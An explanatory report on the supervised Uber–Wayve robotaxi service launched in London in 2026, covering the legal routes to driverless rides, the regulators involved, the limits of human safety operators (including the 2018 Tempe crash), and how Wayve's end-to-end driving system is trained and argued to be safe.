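# Safety operators and the planned move to driverless Uber–Wayve rides in London

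## The September 2026 launch and the two legal routes to a robotaxi

A robotaxi is a taxi or minicab that software drives. Several American and Chinese cities already have robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, but no European city had any by October 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Since 3 September 2026, customers of the ride-hailing company Uber have been able to take supervised rides across London in cars that drive themselves with technology from Wayve, a London company. On these rides, a safety operator, who is a licensed minicab driver, sits in the driver's seat, monitors the car and can take over. Uber and Wayve say that driverless rides, with nobody in the car who controls or has to monitor the driving, will come later, but they have not named a date.

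Removing the operator is both an engineering and a legal problem. The immediate reason for having one is legal, because the cars run as minicabs and a minicab must have a licensed driver. Britain opened a separate route for passenger services without a driver in May 2026, but no company is known to have completed it in London.

### The service

Uber supplies the app, the customers and the cabin design, while Wayve supplies the automated driving system (the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving), which it calls the AI Driver. The car is an electric Ford Mustang Mach-E with cameras and radar around the body. Sandle (2026), in *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis*, reported for Reuters that Uber became Wayve's partner in 2024 and invested in the company, aiming to use Wayve-powered cars in several markets. London is the second European city, after Zagreb,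 where Uber offers robotaxis.

Wayve (2026) said on launch day that anyone who requests an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort, three of the app's ordinary ride classes, may be assigned a Wayve car. The app shows the fare in advance and charges nothing extra for the automated car. Before the car arrives, the rider can accept it or switch to a conventional one. When it arrives, the rider unlocks the doors with the phone and starts the trip. A screen in the cabin, available in 64 languages, shows the car's planned path. The cars go anywhere in London except the airports.

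People who want to try the service can improve their odds by opting in through the app's settings, and Uber (2026) reported that more than 140,000 Londoners had signed up. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counted 12 cars at launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. With more than 11,000 sign-ups per car, most people who signed up will not have ridden in one yet.

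### What TfL approved in August

The cars could carry passengers because Transport for London (TfL) approved up to 15 Wayve vehicles for a one-year trial in early August 2026. TfL licenses the capital's taxis and private hire vehicles, the legal name for minicabs. Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly's Transport Committee, gave the figure of 15 in the Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). She called the approval "not entirely unexpected", since Uber and Wayve had always said they would start with a licensed driver at the wheel.

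Experts assessed Wayve's changes to the Mach-E, such as its six cameras, and found that "they do not compromise passenger safety", a TfL spokesperson said in Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences*. This statement concerns whether a modified car is fit to be a minicab while a qualified driver is present and responsible for it. TfL has not claimed to have decided whether the AI Driver could manage without that driver, which is a much harder question.

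The limit of 15 cars annoyed parts of the taxi trade. For more than a decade, drivers, trade groups and TfL itself had maintained that a licensing authority has no power to cap the number of minicabs. TaxiPoint's *London ‘robocab’ cap sparks awkward question* raised the question of why TfL could limit these minicabs but not the rest. TfL's later description of its decision suggests a possible answer. According to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), TfL said on 28 September that it had cleared vehicle modifications for trials of up to 15 cars, and that the modified cars keep their private hire licences. On that description, the limit is part of the equipment approval rather than a quota on licences. It is unclear whether this distinction would survive a legal challenge.

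Drivers' unions had broader complaints. An organiser for the GMB, which represents thousands of London's private hire drivers, found the decision worrying. The ADCU, a union of app-based drivers, wanted TfL to halt the trial and warned of a "dangerous circumvention of London's licensing standards", as the trade magazine PHTM reported. The ADCU also asked whether the safety drivers would need a private hire licence and whether the driver or the company would be liable in an accident. TfL's terms require the operator to hold the licence and make the operator responsible for the car.

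### A minicab with a driver, or a permit without one

Under the private hire route, the same authority must license the driver, the vehicle and the company that takes the bookings. Autonomous Vehicle International called this a "triple-lock" that the August licences completed. The software has no licence of its own. As Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, someone with a minicab driver's licence must therefore sit at the wheel for the whole trip, ready to step in, and is legally responsible for the car even when the software is driving.

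The trips also follow the government's Code of Practice for Automated Vehicle Trialling. Simon Connick, a deputy director at the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, explained the code in a letter to the Transport Committee dated 23 June, *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026). The code is not legally binding, and a company needs no special permit to test under it. But the company must obey existing road traffic law, and a competent person with the right driving licence must always be ready, able and willing to take control. A company that wants to carry passengers during a trial must also meet the normal rules for carrying passengers, which is why the minicab licences are needed.

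The other route is the automated passenger services (APS) permit, which Parliament created in Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Companies have been able to apply since regulations came into force on 15 May 2026. The idea came from the Law Commissions, which review the law and propose reforms. According to Connick's letter, they reasoned that existing licences suit vehicles with drivers, and that the categories blur once there is no driver. For example, a car club vehicle that can drive its customer to the destination is hard to distinguish from a minicab. Taxi, private hire and bus legislation does not apply to a service covered by an APS permit, so neither does that legislation's requirement for a licensed driver.

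For now the permit belongs to a larger arrangement, the self-driving vehicle pilot scheme. In its guidance for applicants, the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the government separates "trialling", which involves a safety driver, from "piloting", which does not. A successful pilot application for a passenger service yields three things:

- a vehicle special order, which exempts the car from named rules (the rule against leaving a vehicle unattended, for instance) subject to conditions;
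- a listing, the Transport Secretary's formal recognition that the vehicle can safely and lawfully drive itself;
- the APS permit.

The two regimes differ in whether someone must monitor the vehicle. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a vehicle is driving itself only if no individual is controlling it and no individual needs to monitor it. A car that needs its operator to watch the road does not meet that definition, however good the software is and however rarely the operator touches the wheel. Uber and Wayve could run the supervised service for the full year without a single takeover and still need the special order, the listing and the permit, because the service is not an early stage of the permit process. It would, however, give them evidence. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, welcomed the supervised stage for that reason in the University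 of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, but warned that nobody can assume technology tested elsewhere is ready for London.

### Did the companies have a choice?

Popa writes that the permit scheme expressly allows trials with or without a safety driver. If so, Uber and Wayve chose the older route when the newer one was also available, and the operator is there as much because of their choice as because of the law.

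In practice the choice looks narrower. DVSA's application page, *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, is for services "without a safety driver". The Department for Transport likewise tells applicants that a deployment which needs a safety driver is unsuitable for the pilot scheme, yet the same guidance specifies which licence a safety driver must hold in a taxi-like service. The legislation probably leaves room for supervised services under a permit, but the officials who run the pilot scheme seem to be taking applications only for cars that don't need an operator. In the summer of 2026, a company in Wayve's position might therefore have found that it had no way to apply for a permit for a supervised service, even though the law allowed one.

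Nobody has fully explained the decision. In June a BBC journalist who had heard that Uber wanted to use private hire licences wrote in *London's driverless revolution* that the company had not confirmed this and that the move would be contentious. TfL told the journalist that private hire licensing stays open where a vehicle "retains a driver who is responsible for the driving task", with any modifications subject to its approval. That is a reason TfL could agree to the request, but it doesn't explain why the companies made it. The closest to an explanation came from Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, who told Reuters that the launch would "build credibility with consumers as well as with the government".

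Both routes go through TfL, but the private hire route avoids the national assessment of whether the car can drive itself. A company that intended to keep an operator on board anyway can therefore put off a lot of work.

### Who decides before a driverless ride

Four public bodies matter most. The Department for Transport, the ministry under the Transport Secretary, makes the rules and runs the pilot scheme. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) judges whether the vehicle can drive itself safely. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) assesses the company that will operate the service and grants APS permits on the Transport Secretary's behalf. TfL, part of London's government, not the ministry, must consent before DVSA can permit a taxi-like service in the city.

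| Decision | Who takes it | What is at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle special order | VCA, for the Transport Secretary | Whether the car may use public roads despite breaching named rules, and on what conditions |
| Listing | Transport Secretary | Whether the car can safely and lawfully drive itself |
| Local consent | TfL | Whether London agrees to the service |
| APS permit | DVSA, for the Transport Secretary | Whether the company may carry passengers without a driver |

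The steps in the table can overlap, since DVSA can assess the permit application while the VCA is still examining the car. DVSA must also consult the emergency services and the traffic authorities that the service would substantially affect. They have no veto, but an unresolved objection can lead DVSA to delay the permit, add conditions to it or refuse it.

TfL licenses minicabs and could set the terms of the August trial itself, but for driverless services it can only give or withhold consent to a permit that another body grants. Connick defended this division of powers, saying that safety standards should be the same across Great Britain while local bodies judge local effects. He told the committee that the government had no plans to change it.

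### What the companies and the government have said about timing

The companies have said publicly that an operator will be on board at first and that fully driverless rides will begin "at some point in the future", in the words of the Reuters report. Uber says it will add vehicles in line with "rider demand, readiness, and regulation". Readiness and regulation would apply at least as much to removing the operator. Neither company has announced a threshold, such as a number of miles or a rate of takeovers, at which it would consider the operator unnecessary.

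The government has given more specific dates, but they have slipped. The London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* (2026) records that in June 2025 the government promised small-scale services without a safety driver for spring 2026. The regulations arrived that spring, and applications opened on 22 May. The government's press release that day, *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026), raised the prospect of passengers booking journeys "later this year" and named Wayve as one of the operators. In the same release, Sarah Gates, a vice-president at Wayve, was more careful, saying she looked forward to bringing "our supervised passenger service" to market in 2026. Readers who missed the word "supervised" could easily have expected rides without a safety driver by the end of the year.

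The Department for Transport expects to bring the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act into force in late 2027. Permits that DVSA grants before then will probably last no more than 12 to 18 months. So if London's first driverless service starts before the full Act is in force, it will be temporary.

People disagree about who is to blame for the delay. Reuters listed delays at TfL among the barriers to driverless services. Anonymous sources had earlier told the *Financial Times* that they blamed TfL's refusal to produce the guidelines companies needed. Kersley, who spent two weeks interviewing people at TfL and the companies, thought the causes were much more complicated and included infighting at TfL, City Hall politics and the limits of the technology. TfL's guidance on consent is missing. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee noted that TfL had promised to publish it but had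 given no timeframe. The Assembly was also putting little political pressure on TfL to hurry. Russell had said in August that the committee, which still had many questions about safeguarding passengers, would not expect TfL to consent to full autonomy at this stage.

### How far the applications had got

The best evidence that TfL is not the only obstacle is Popa's report in The Next Web on 4 September, the day after the launch, that no operator in London had completed even stage one of the permit process.

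Stage one is most probably the "VSO (vehicle special order) pre-assessment", although the Department for Transport does not number the stages in its guidance. Before applying, a company is supposed to hold extensive talks with the VCA, DVSA and the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, starting with questions about its vehicle, driving system and commercial plans. The assessment itself begins with the pre-assessment, in which officials look at the company's organisation and what its system can do, possibly with a driving demonstration, and decide whether there is enough evidence of capability to go on to a formal application. *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, gives the same order, with pre-assessment followed by a review of the safety case (the structured argument that the system is free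 from unreasonable risk), then confirmatory tests and an on-site evaluation.

If so, in early September no company had yet satisfied national officials that its evidence was worth a full review. TfL's consent plays no part in that step, so its missing guidance cannot be the whole explanation. The missing guidance could still have slowed things indirectly, because a company may hesitate to build an application around criteria it hasn't seen.

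A July statement by techUK, a trade association whose members include companies preparing to deploy in London, seems to conflict with this. techUK said that self-driving passenger services would arrive in 2026, pending TfL's approval of "the pilot applications now under consideration". This wording suggests that applications were well advanced and waiting only on TfL. Both accounts can be true if techUK used "applications" loosely to mean proposals that officials were discussing or pre-assessing. Where they conflict, Popa's account seems more reliable because it is later and more specific, and because techUK was arguing for approval at the time.

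On 1 November, EconoTimes still described the Uber–Wayve rides as supervised private hire trips with a licensed driver on board. As of early December 2026, there is no known announcement of a permit, a listing or TfL's consent for any driverless passenger service in London. It is hard to tell from outside whether Wayve or anyone else has now passed the pre-assessment, or whether Uber and Wayve have applied for a driverless permit.

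Uber and Wayve's rivals are not obviously ahead. Waymo, which provides more than 500,000 driverless rides a week in the United States, said in May that it hoped to join London's transport network through the pilot scheme. By July it was "gearing up to launch", according to Wright in *How will ‘robotaxis’ work in London?* Freenow, a taxi app owned by the American ride-hailing company Lyft, is working with Apollo Go, the robotaxi arm of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They began testing in the borough of Brent on 28 July with safety operators in the cars. They expect to carry the public in 2027 but have not said whether anyone will be in the driver's seat then.

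## What the safety operator does, and how reliably a person can do it

The software does most of the driving on a supervised ride. The operator must watch the road as a driver would, keep track of what the software is doing, and take over before a mistake causes a collision. Psychologists have long known that people are bad at this kind of work, and there is some evidence that they get worse at it as the machine improves. An operator still makes the car safer, but it's hard to say by how much.

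### A ride from the operator's seat

The operator begins by handing control to the software. On a demonstration ride from Wayve's base, a reporter for The Verge heard a shrill buzz at the handover and thought the change would have been hard to notice without it. The car had a big red emergency stop button in the centre console. The operator can also intervene by grabbing the wheel or tapping the brakes, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

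Accounts differ on where the operator's hands go in the meantime. The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May* (2026) describes a Bloomberg reporter's ride in which the operator's hands hovered over the wheel. In a New York Times report that also ran as The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026), the operator's hands rested on their lap while the wheel turned by itself. Perhaps these were two people with different habits. The operator's feet are harder for a passenger to see but probably matter more, because the usual response to danger on a city street is to brake, and a foot already over the pedal saves part of a second.

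The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) states that the operator should monitor both the traffic and the vehicle's systems, and be able to resume control even if the system issues no takeover demand (a signal for the human to drive). An operator who waits for an alarm will miss the mistakes that the software doesn't detect, which are likely to be the worst ones.

Two takeovers from launch week give some idea of when operators step in. At a junction by Big Ben, the operator briefly took control during a demonstration ride for the news agency AFP. Wayve's Kaity Fischer responded, according to Naharnet's *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*, that the service had started with operators on board to keep people safe at such moments. Arise News' *Uber, Wayve Launch London’s First Robotaxi Service* describes the other takeover in more detail. The first British journalist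 to ride as a customer had a largely smooth trip past a demonstration outside Parliament and through roadworks. Then, on a narrow side road, the rear doors of a parked van appeared to swing open. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded inside it, and the operator took control.

Wayve later said that the operator had chosen to intervene and that it was confident the system would have coped. Wayve may be right, but the operator had to decide before anyone could know, and a good operator will sometimes take over from software that was about to do the right thing. The number of takeovers is therefore hard to interpret as evidence about the software, as a later section explains. Many trips have no takeovers. For example, a report on Newswav describes a 15-minute demonstration in June in which the operator did not need to step in.

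The Code recommends that the car record data at least ten times a second. This should include whether the car is in manual or automated mode, its speed and position, the steering and braking commands, what the sensors detect nearby, and any operator intervention and its time. For an incident, the recorder should keep at least the 30 seconds before and the 15 seconds after, at 50 readings a second. At a minimum, investigators should be able to tell who or what was controlling the car.

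### "Ready, able and willing"

The Code doesn't define the three words of its central requirement separately, but most of its guidance on operators can be sorted under them.

The requirement that the operator be "able" is the easiest to check. The operator must hold a driving licence for that type of vehicle, even if the software drives the whole way, and the department strongly recommends several years' driving experience. Companies should not use people whose driving record suggests a risk to the public. They should train operators in what the system can and cannot do, preferably with extensive practice on closed tracks, and in how control passes between person and car. The car should clearly show which mode it is in and let the operator retake control quickly. If the operator does not respond to a prompt to take over, the car should slow down, stop or pull over somewhere safe, as far as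 is reasonably possible.

Being "ready" means being alert, so companies should have procedures against fatigue. The Code suggests limiting daily hours and the length of each stint but doesn't give a number. While the software is driving, operators must still obey the ordinary rules on screen use, and they should keep looking where a driver would look, partly to avoid confusing other road users.

There is less guidance on "willing", although it may be the hardest condition to meet in a commercial service. An operator carrying a paying passenger or a journalist has some reason to wait another half-second before taking over from the software. Wayve's public response to the van incident was at least consistent with letting operators act on their own judgement.

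These details come from the November 2023 text of the Code, and some may have changed. The Department for Transport revised the Code on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to the change log of its *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). The core requirement probably has not changed, since Connick described it to the London Assembly in the same three words the day before the revision.

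*PAS 1884*, from the British standards body BSI, gives guidance on the responsibilities, skills and training of safety operators. BSI's *PAS 1881:2026* sets requirements for the safety case for a trial in which an operator inside the vehicle continuously monitors it and can intervene. The operator is one of the protections in that safety case, so a company can't reuse the case unchanged after removing the operator.

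Wayve and Uber say that their operators are trained, but they haven't published the syllabus. Wayve's job advertisement *Vehicle Safety Operator* (2025) asked for a clean UK licence, at least eight years' driving experience, mainly in Britain, and no at-fault insurance claims in the past three years. The duties in Wayve's more recent *Vehicle Safety Operator* advertisement include monitoring the AI, responding to hazards, evaluating the AI during tests and giving expert feedback. Both advertisements were for test work, so the standard for the Uber service could be different.

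The TfL licence adds a criminal record check, a medical, an English requirement, and tests of map reading and the rules for minicab drivers. These are sensible requirements for someone who carries the public, but none of them tests whether a person can supervise software for a whole shift.

### Why watching is harder than driving

A driver who stops paying attention gets quick feedback because the car drifts or the gap in front closes, but a safety operator doesn't, because the software keeps the car in its lane. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied such lapses of attention in the 1940s for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and try to spot its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

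The same thing happens with automated cars. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton asked 22 young adults to sit in a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes and look out for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions. By the end, they detected about 30% fewer of the hazards than at the start and reacted more slowly to the ones they did detect, even though they had no phone or other task to distract them.

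People who are watching the road may still trust the car too much to act on what they see. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues, reports three track experiments with 106 drivers. Drivers supervised a car that drove almost faultlessly for about 30 minutes, then headed for a stationary car or a large bag without responding to it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 supervising drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. They seem to have expected the car to deal with it until it was too late.

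A person whose attention has wandered also needs time to work out what is going on. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 people in a simulator, travelling at 70 mph, took to resume control when the car asked them to. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for people who had been reading. Times varied widely even among those who had only been watching, from about 2 seconds to more than 25. There was no emergency, so these times show how long people like to take rather than the fastest they can manage.

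These findings don't apply directly to Wayve's operators in London. The participants were ordinary drivers, while Wayve's operators are experienced and trained for the job. London traffic is also much busier than a simulated motorway, which probably makes it easier to stay alert. But the experiments lasted less than an hour, whereas operators supervise the car every working day, and its software may go many trips without a serious mistake. It is unclear how these differences balance out. Data on professional operators over months would settle the question, but the companies that hold such data rarely publish it.

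### What a second is worth at 20 mph

Many London streets have a 20 mph limit. At that speed a car covers about 8.9 metres every second. If an operator needs two seconds to notice a hazard, realise that the software isn't dealing with it and press the brake, the car travels about 18 metres before it starts to slow. Based on the Highway Code's braking distance, it then needs about 6 more metres to stop on a dry road, for a total of about 24. The Highway Code gives a total of 12 metres for an ordinary driver, which assumes a reaction time of about 0.7 seconds.

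Even an attentive operator may take those two seconds because they have an extra decision to make. A driver who sees someone step into the road brakes, but an operator knows that the software will probably brake and first has to judge whether it will.

A safety operator has little time to notice that the car isn't braking and step in. To stop smoothly from 20 mph, at a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a car must start braking about 13 metres before the hazard. An emergency stop takes about 6 metres. An operator who waits to see whether the smooth braking starts therefore has about 7 metres in which to notice that it hasn't and start braking hard. The car covers that distance in 0.8 seconds, which is barely longer than the reaction time of an alert driver who has nothing to decide.

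A careful operator can't wait for proof that the software has failed. They can take over early, which leads to many unnecessary takeovers, or trust the software in situations it usually handles and accept that a rare failure may come too fast to correct.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The best-known failure of a safety operator involved Uber, which was then developing its own self-driving cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. This was the first known case of a self-driving test car killing a pedestrian.

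The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched back and forth between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

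The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, so the car began to slow and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit her at about 39 mph. Uber also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

Vasquez, the remaining safeguard, had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, mostly down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

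The investigators also listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but its managers rarely reviewed the recordings. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which the NTSB thought had made the lack of oversight worse.

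In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had by then sold its self-driving division, and its London cars use Wayve's software.

In Tempe, both the operator and Uber's supervision of her failed. She was watching television at the wheel, which is far worse than the slow loss of attention that Greenlee and colleagues measured. But her job was to catch the software's mistakes, and Uber had no working way of knowing whether she was doing it. Any company that relies on a person as a safeguard also has to check that the person is paying attention.

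### What helps, and what Wayve is known to do

A camera that tracks the operator's gaze is the obvious response to the Tempe crash, provided that someone acts on what it records, preferably at once. The Code calls for companies to have a process to monitor operators' awareness and capture distraction, but it doesn't specify a camera. A camera would catch an operator looking at a phone, but it would not have helped much with the drivers in Victor's experiments, who were looking straight at the obstacle.

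Limits on hours help with fatigue, but if attention declines within 40 minutes, frequent breaks probably matter more than the length of the shift. A second person can also watch the road, or take over the notes and screens so that the operator has only one job. The Code advises companies to consider a back-up operator, but a second person is expensive and takes up a seat, and each may assume that the other is watching. For excessive trust, the best of these remedies is probably practice on a track with deliberate faults, where operators experience the car failing to brake, because the problem is what they expect the car to do.

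Some of Wayve's measures are known. The cars reporters rode in had the buzzer or the stop button, and the company requires extensive driving experience in its job advertisements. Another advertisement, *Head of Operational Safety*, describes a manager in charge of incident response and of operational safety managers in Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. Accounts of the London rides mention one operator, not two.

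As far as is known, Wayve has not said whether a camera monitors its London operators, how long they work without a break, or how it tests their attention. The Mach-E is sold in Britain with a driver-facing camera for Ford's hands-free motorway system, so suitable hardware exists for this model, but it is unclear whether Wayve uses it. Wayve could easily publish this information, and the Code already encourages companies to release a public version of their safety case.

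### Supervised and driverless cars compared

Siddartha Khastgir said on launch day that supervision lets the companies learn "in a safe and controlled manner" (University of Warwick, *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides*, 2026). That description is fair if the alternative is running the same software on the same streets with nobody at the wheel, but supervision doesn't guarantee that the operator will catch everything.

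Better software can make a supervised car more dangerous for a while. In an invented example, the software makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and an alert operator catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 10,000 miles. If the software improves to one mistake every 1,000 miles, but the operator relaxes and catches only 80%, one gets through every 5,000 miles, twice as often as before. Nobody knows whether Wayve's cars are close to the point where this would happen, but the possibility is a reason not to treat indefinite supervision as the cautious choice.

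The case for removing the operator therefore shouldn't have to meet a standard of perfect supervision, which no supervised car meets either. The added risk depends on the share of dangerous mistakes the operator catches. Unless the software has improved or the company has found another safeguard, removing an operator who catches nine in ten will let ten times as many through, while removing one who catches half will let through twice as many. Removing operators also eliminates their own errors, such as braking hard for no reason or being unsure who is driving. Uber and Wayve have not published an estimate of the share their operators catch. It would be difficult to produce, because after a takeover like the one beside the van, nobody can see what the software would have done.

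## How Wayve's driving system works and how the company argues that it is safe

Once the operator leaves, the software and the car have to handle every mistake the operator would have caught. Wayve's software is one large neural network that learned to drive from examples, and nobody can read it to find out what it will do at a particular junction. Wayve therefore has to argue that the system is safe mainly from tests, some of them in computer-generated video. That can be a good argument, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence for it. The cars now on Uber also probably lack the backup hardware they would need to drive without an operator.

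### From sensors to steering

Wayve's cars sense their surroundings mainly with cameras. The fullest description of the hardware is in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (Dickmann, 2025), by a radar engineer who rode in one of the company's German test cars, also a Mach-E. Dickmann describes a ring of cameras covering every direction, a radar at the front and a rack of NVIDIA-based computers under the boot floor. The car had no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

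It is less clear whether the London cars have lidar. eWeek's *Uber's London Robotaxi Waitlist Signals a Bigger Autonomous Ride-Hailing Push* and Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* both mention it, while Wayve referred only to "surround sensors" at the launch. Some of these accounts may describe other test cars. Wayve wants to keep the sensors cheap. Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi* reports that Wayve puts their cost at $1,000 to $2,000 per car, compared with outside estimates that start at around $30,000 for a Waymo.

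Each camera image reaches the computer as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of every pixel. Together, the cameras and other sensors supply tens of millions of numbers ten times a second, according to Ingenia. At 20 mph the car moves about 90 centimetres between batches. The neural network multiplies and adds the numbers in each batch in a long series of steps, using stored values called parameters. The result is a plan for how the car should move, which becomes commands to the steering, accelerator and brakes.

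"End-to-end" means that training adjusts this whole chain together, with the single goal of driving well. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, the investor Pat Grady described the design as "sensor inputs, motion output, gigantic neural net in the middle". Alex Kendall, Wayve's co-founder and chief executive, agreed that this was right at a very simple level.

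The older approach splits driving among separate modules. A perception module finds and labels the objects around the car, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planning module chooses a path, often under hand-written rules. Each module passes on a short summary, such as "cyclist, 12 metres ahead, moving left". Engineers can read these summaries to see which module went wrong, but the planner doesn't receive anything the summaries leave out, such as the cyclist's glance over her shoulder. An end-to-end network can use that glance if such glances helped predict what drivers did in its training data.

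End-to-end and modular designs overlap in practice. Waymo, Wayve's best-known rival, also depends heavily on learned networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system whose components exchange learned representations, which Waymo considers better than either a pure end-to-end or a modular design.

### Learning from recorded driving

The basic method is imitation. A training program feeds the network a moment from a recorded drive, compares the network's plan with what the human driver did, and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the two closer. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network drives roughly like the people in the recordings. For example, it learns to stop at red lights because those drivers did, even though no one wrote a rule telling it to.

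Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, however, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover from there. A network that makes a small error can end up in an unfamiliar position and then make a bigger one. Safety drivers' takeovers provide some of these missing examples, because each one shows what a person did from exactly the position the software had got into. Wayve used both recorded driving and safety drivers' corrections in its early training, according to Ingenia. In a 2018 experiment, *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall and colleagues taught a car to follow a lane by rewarding it for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. Operators' takeovers on Uber trips may provide similar training data, though Wayve hasn't said how it uses them.

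The AI Driver also works without high-definition maps, the detailed surveys of lanes, kerbs and signals that many robotaxi companies prepare before they enter a city. It still needs directions to the destination, much as a person with a satnav does. Both companies say the system doesn't rely on high-definition maps, so eWeek probably mistook the collection of training data for map-making when it reported that Wayve was mapping London. Driving without these maps helps in a city where roadworks can change a street overnight, but the car loses a second source of information about things its sensors may not see, such as a stop line under snow or a traffic light behind a lorry.

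### The argument over proof

Christian Senger, who runs Volkswagen's self-driving business, told Autocar in September 2025 that "Regulators in Europe will not accept end-to-end AI", because a company can't prove how such a system works. He had an interest in saying this, since Volkswagen competes with Wayve and its own robotaxis use a system from the supplier Mobileye that combines learned and rule-based driving, but the problem he raised is serious.

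Wayve's network has no hand-written rule that makes the car give way at zebra crossings, so an engineer can't check this behaviour by finding and reading the rule. The behaviour comes from a huge number of parameters that also affect everything else the network does. The car might give way at a thousand crossings and fail at the next one for a reason nobody thought of.

The network may also have learned the right behaviour from the wrong cue. In a standard example from research on imitation learning, a network can see the car's dashboard and learns to brake whenever the brake indicator lights up. This matches the recordings perfectly, because the light always came on when the human braked, but on the road the network would never start braking by itself. Wayve's engineers would surely catch this error, but subtler versions are harder to find.

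Updates to a learned model are also harder to check than changes to hand-written rules. An engineer who changes a rule about zebra crossings can be fairly confident that roundabouts are unaffected. Retraining changes parameters that the model uses in many situations, so a model that has improved at crossings may have become worse at roundabouts. Each new version needs testing in all kinds of driving, and miles driven by the old version are weaker evidence that the new one is safe.

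Wayve has a good answer to part of the objection that its system is hard to inspect. After Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, investigators could see exactly how Uber's software had kept reclassifying her because parts of it were inspectable, but that had not prevented the crash. A network that learns directly from video needn't sort a woman pushing a bicycle into a fixed category before reacting to her, although its training data could have gaps that are just as dangerous. Modern modular systems also use learned networks to recognise objects, so nobody can check them line by line from start to finish either.

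"You're never going to see everything in your training data," Kendall told Autocar, so the system has to learn general concepts that it can apply to new situations. Wayve says it is the only company to have driven in more than 500 cities without training there first. That is impressive evidence that its driving skill transfers to new places, but weaker evidence about rare, serious mistakes, since a short visit to each city could easily pass without one. This evidence also matters less for London, where Wayve has been training since 2018.

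Using a single general driving model could make some of the safety work easier. Dickmann, who worked on earlier modular systems, recalls that every new place or vehicle meant redoing parts of the engineering and the safety case. Wayve's design lets the company run the same tests on the same model in many cities and learn from all of them. Even so, after a smooth ride, Dickmann expected the safety case and explainability to be the hardest issues for end-to-end systems.

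Senger's claim is too strong if good statistics count as proof. Doctors prescribe some medicines without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. But a medicine stays the same after its trial, while a retrained model is closer to a new medicine, so someone has to repeat many of the tests for each release. Nearly all the evidence that the model is safe has to come from those tests. Kendall seems to accept much of this. He told Sequoia Capital that Wayve can't just add data and hope the errors go away. It also needs a design that is "functionally safe", meaning protected against faults in its own parts, and a safety case about how the car behaves.

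### What counts as enough test data

Wayve calls its approach to safety "Safety 2.0". Much of the related public research comes from DriveSafeAI, a £1.9 million project with the University of Warwick. The project covers scenario generation, system architecture, model evaluation and simulator validation, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

One result is OASISS, a method for judging the data that developers use to train and test a driving system. According to University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025), an assessor first checks whether the data covers everything the car could meet, including conditions outside its operational design domain. The data for a London car that isn't meant to drive in snow should still include snow, because it sometimes snows there. The assessor then checks whether the data reflects how often each condition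 occurs. Where the data falls short, the developer can argue that the system is still safe.

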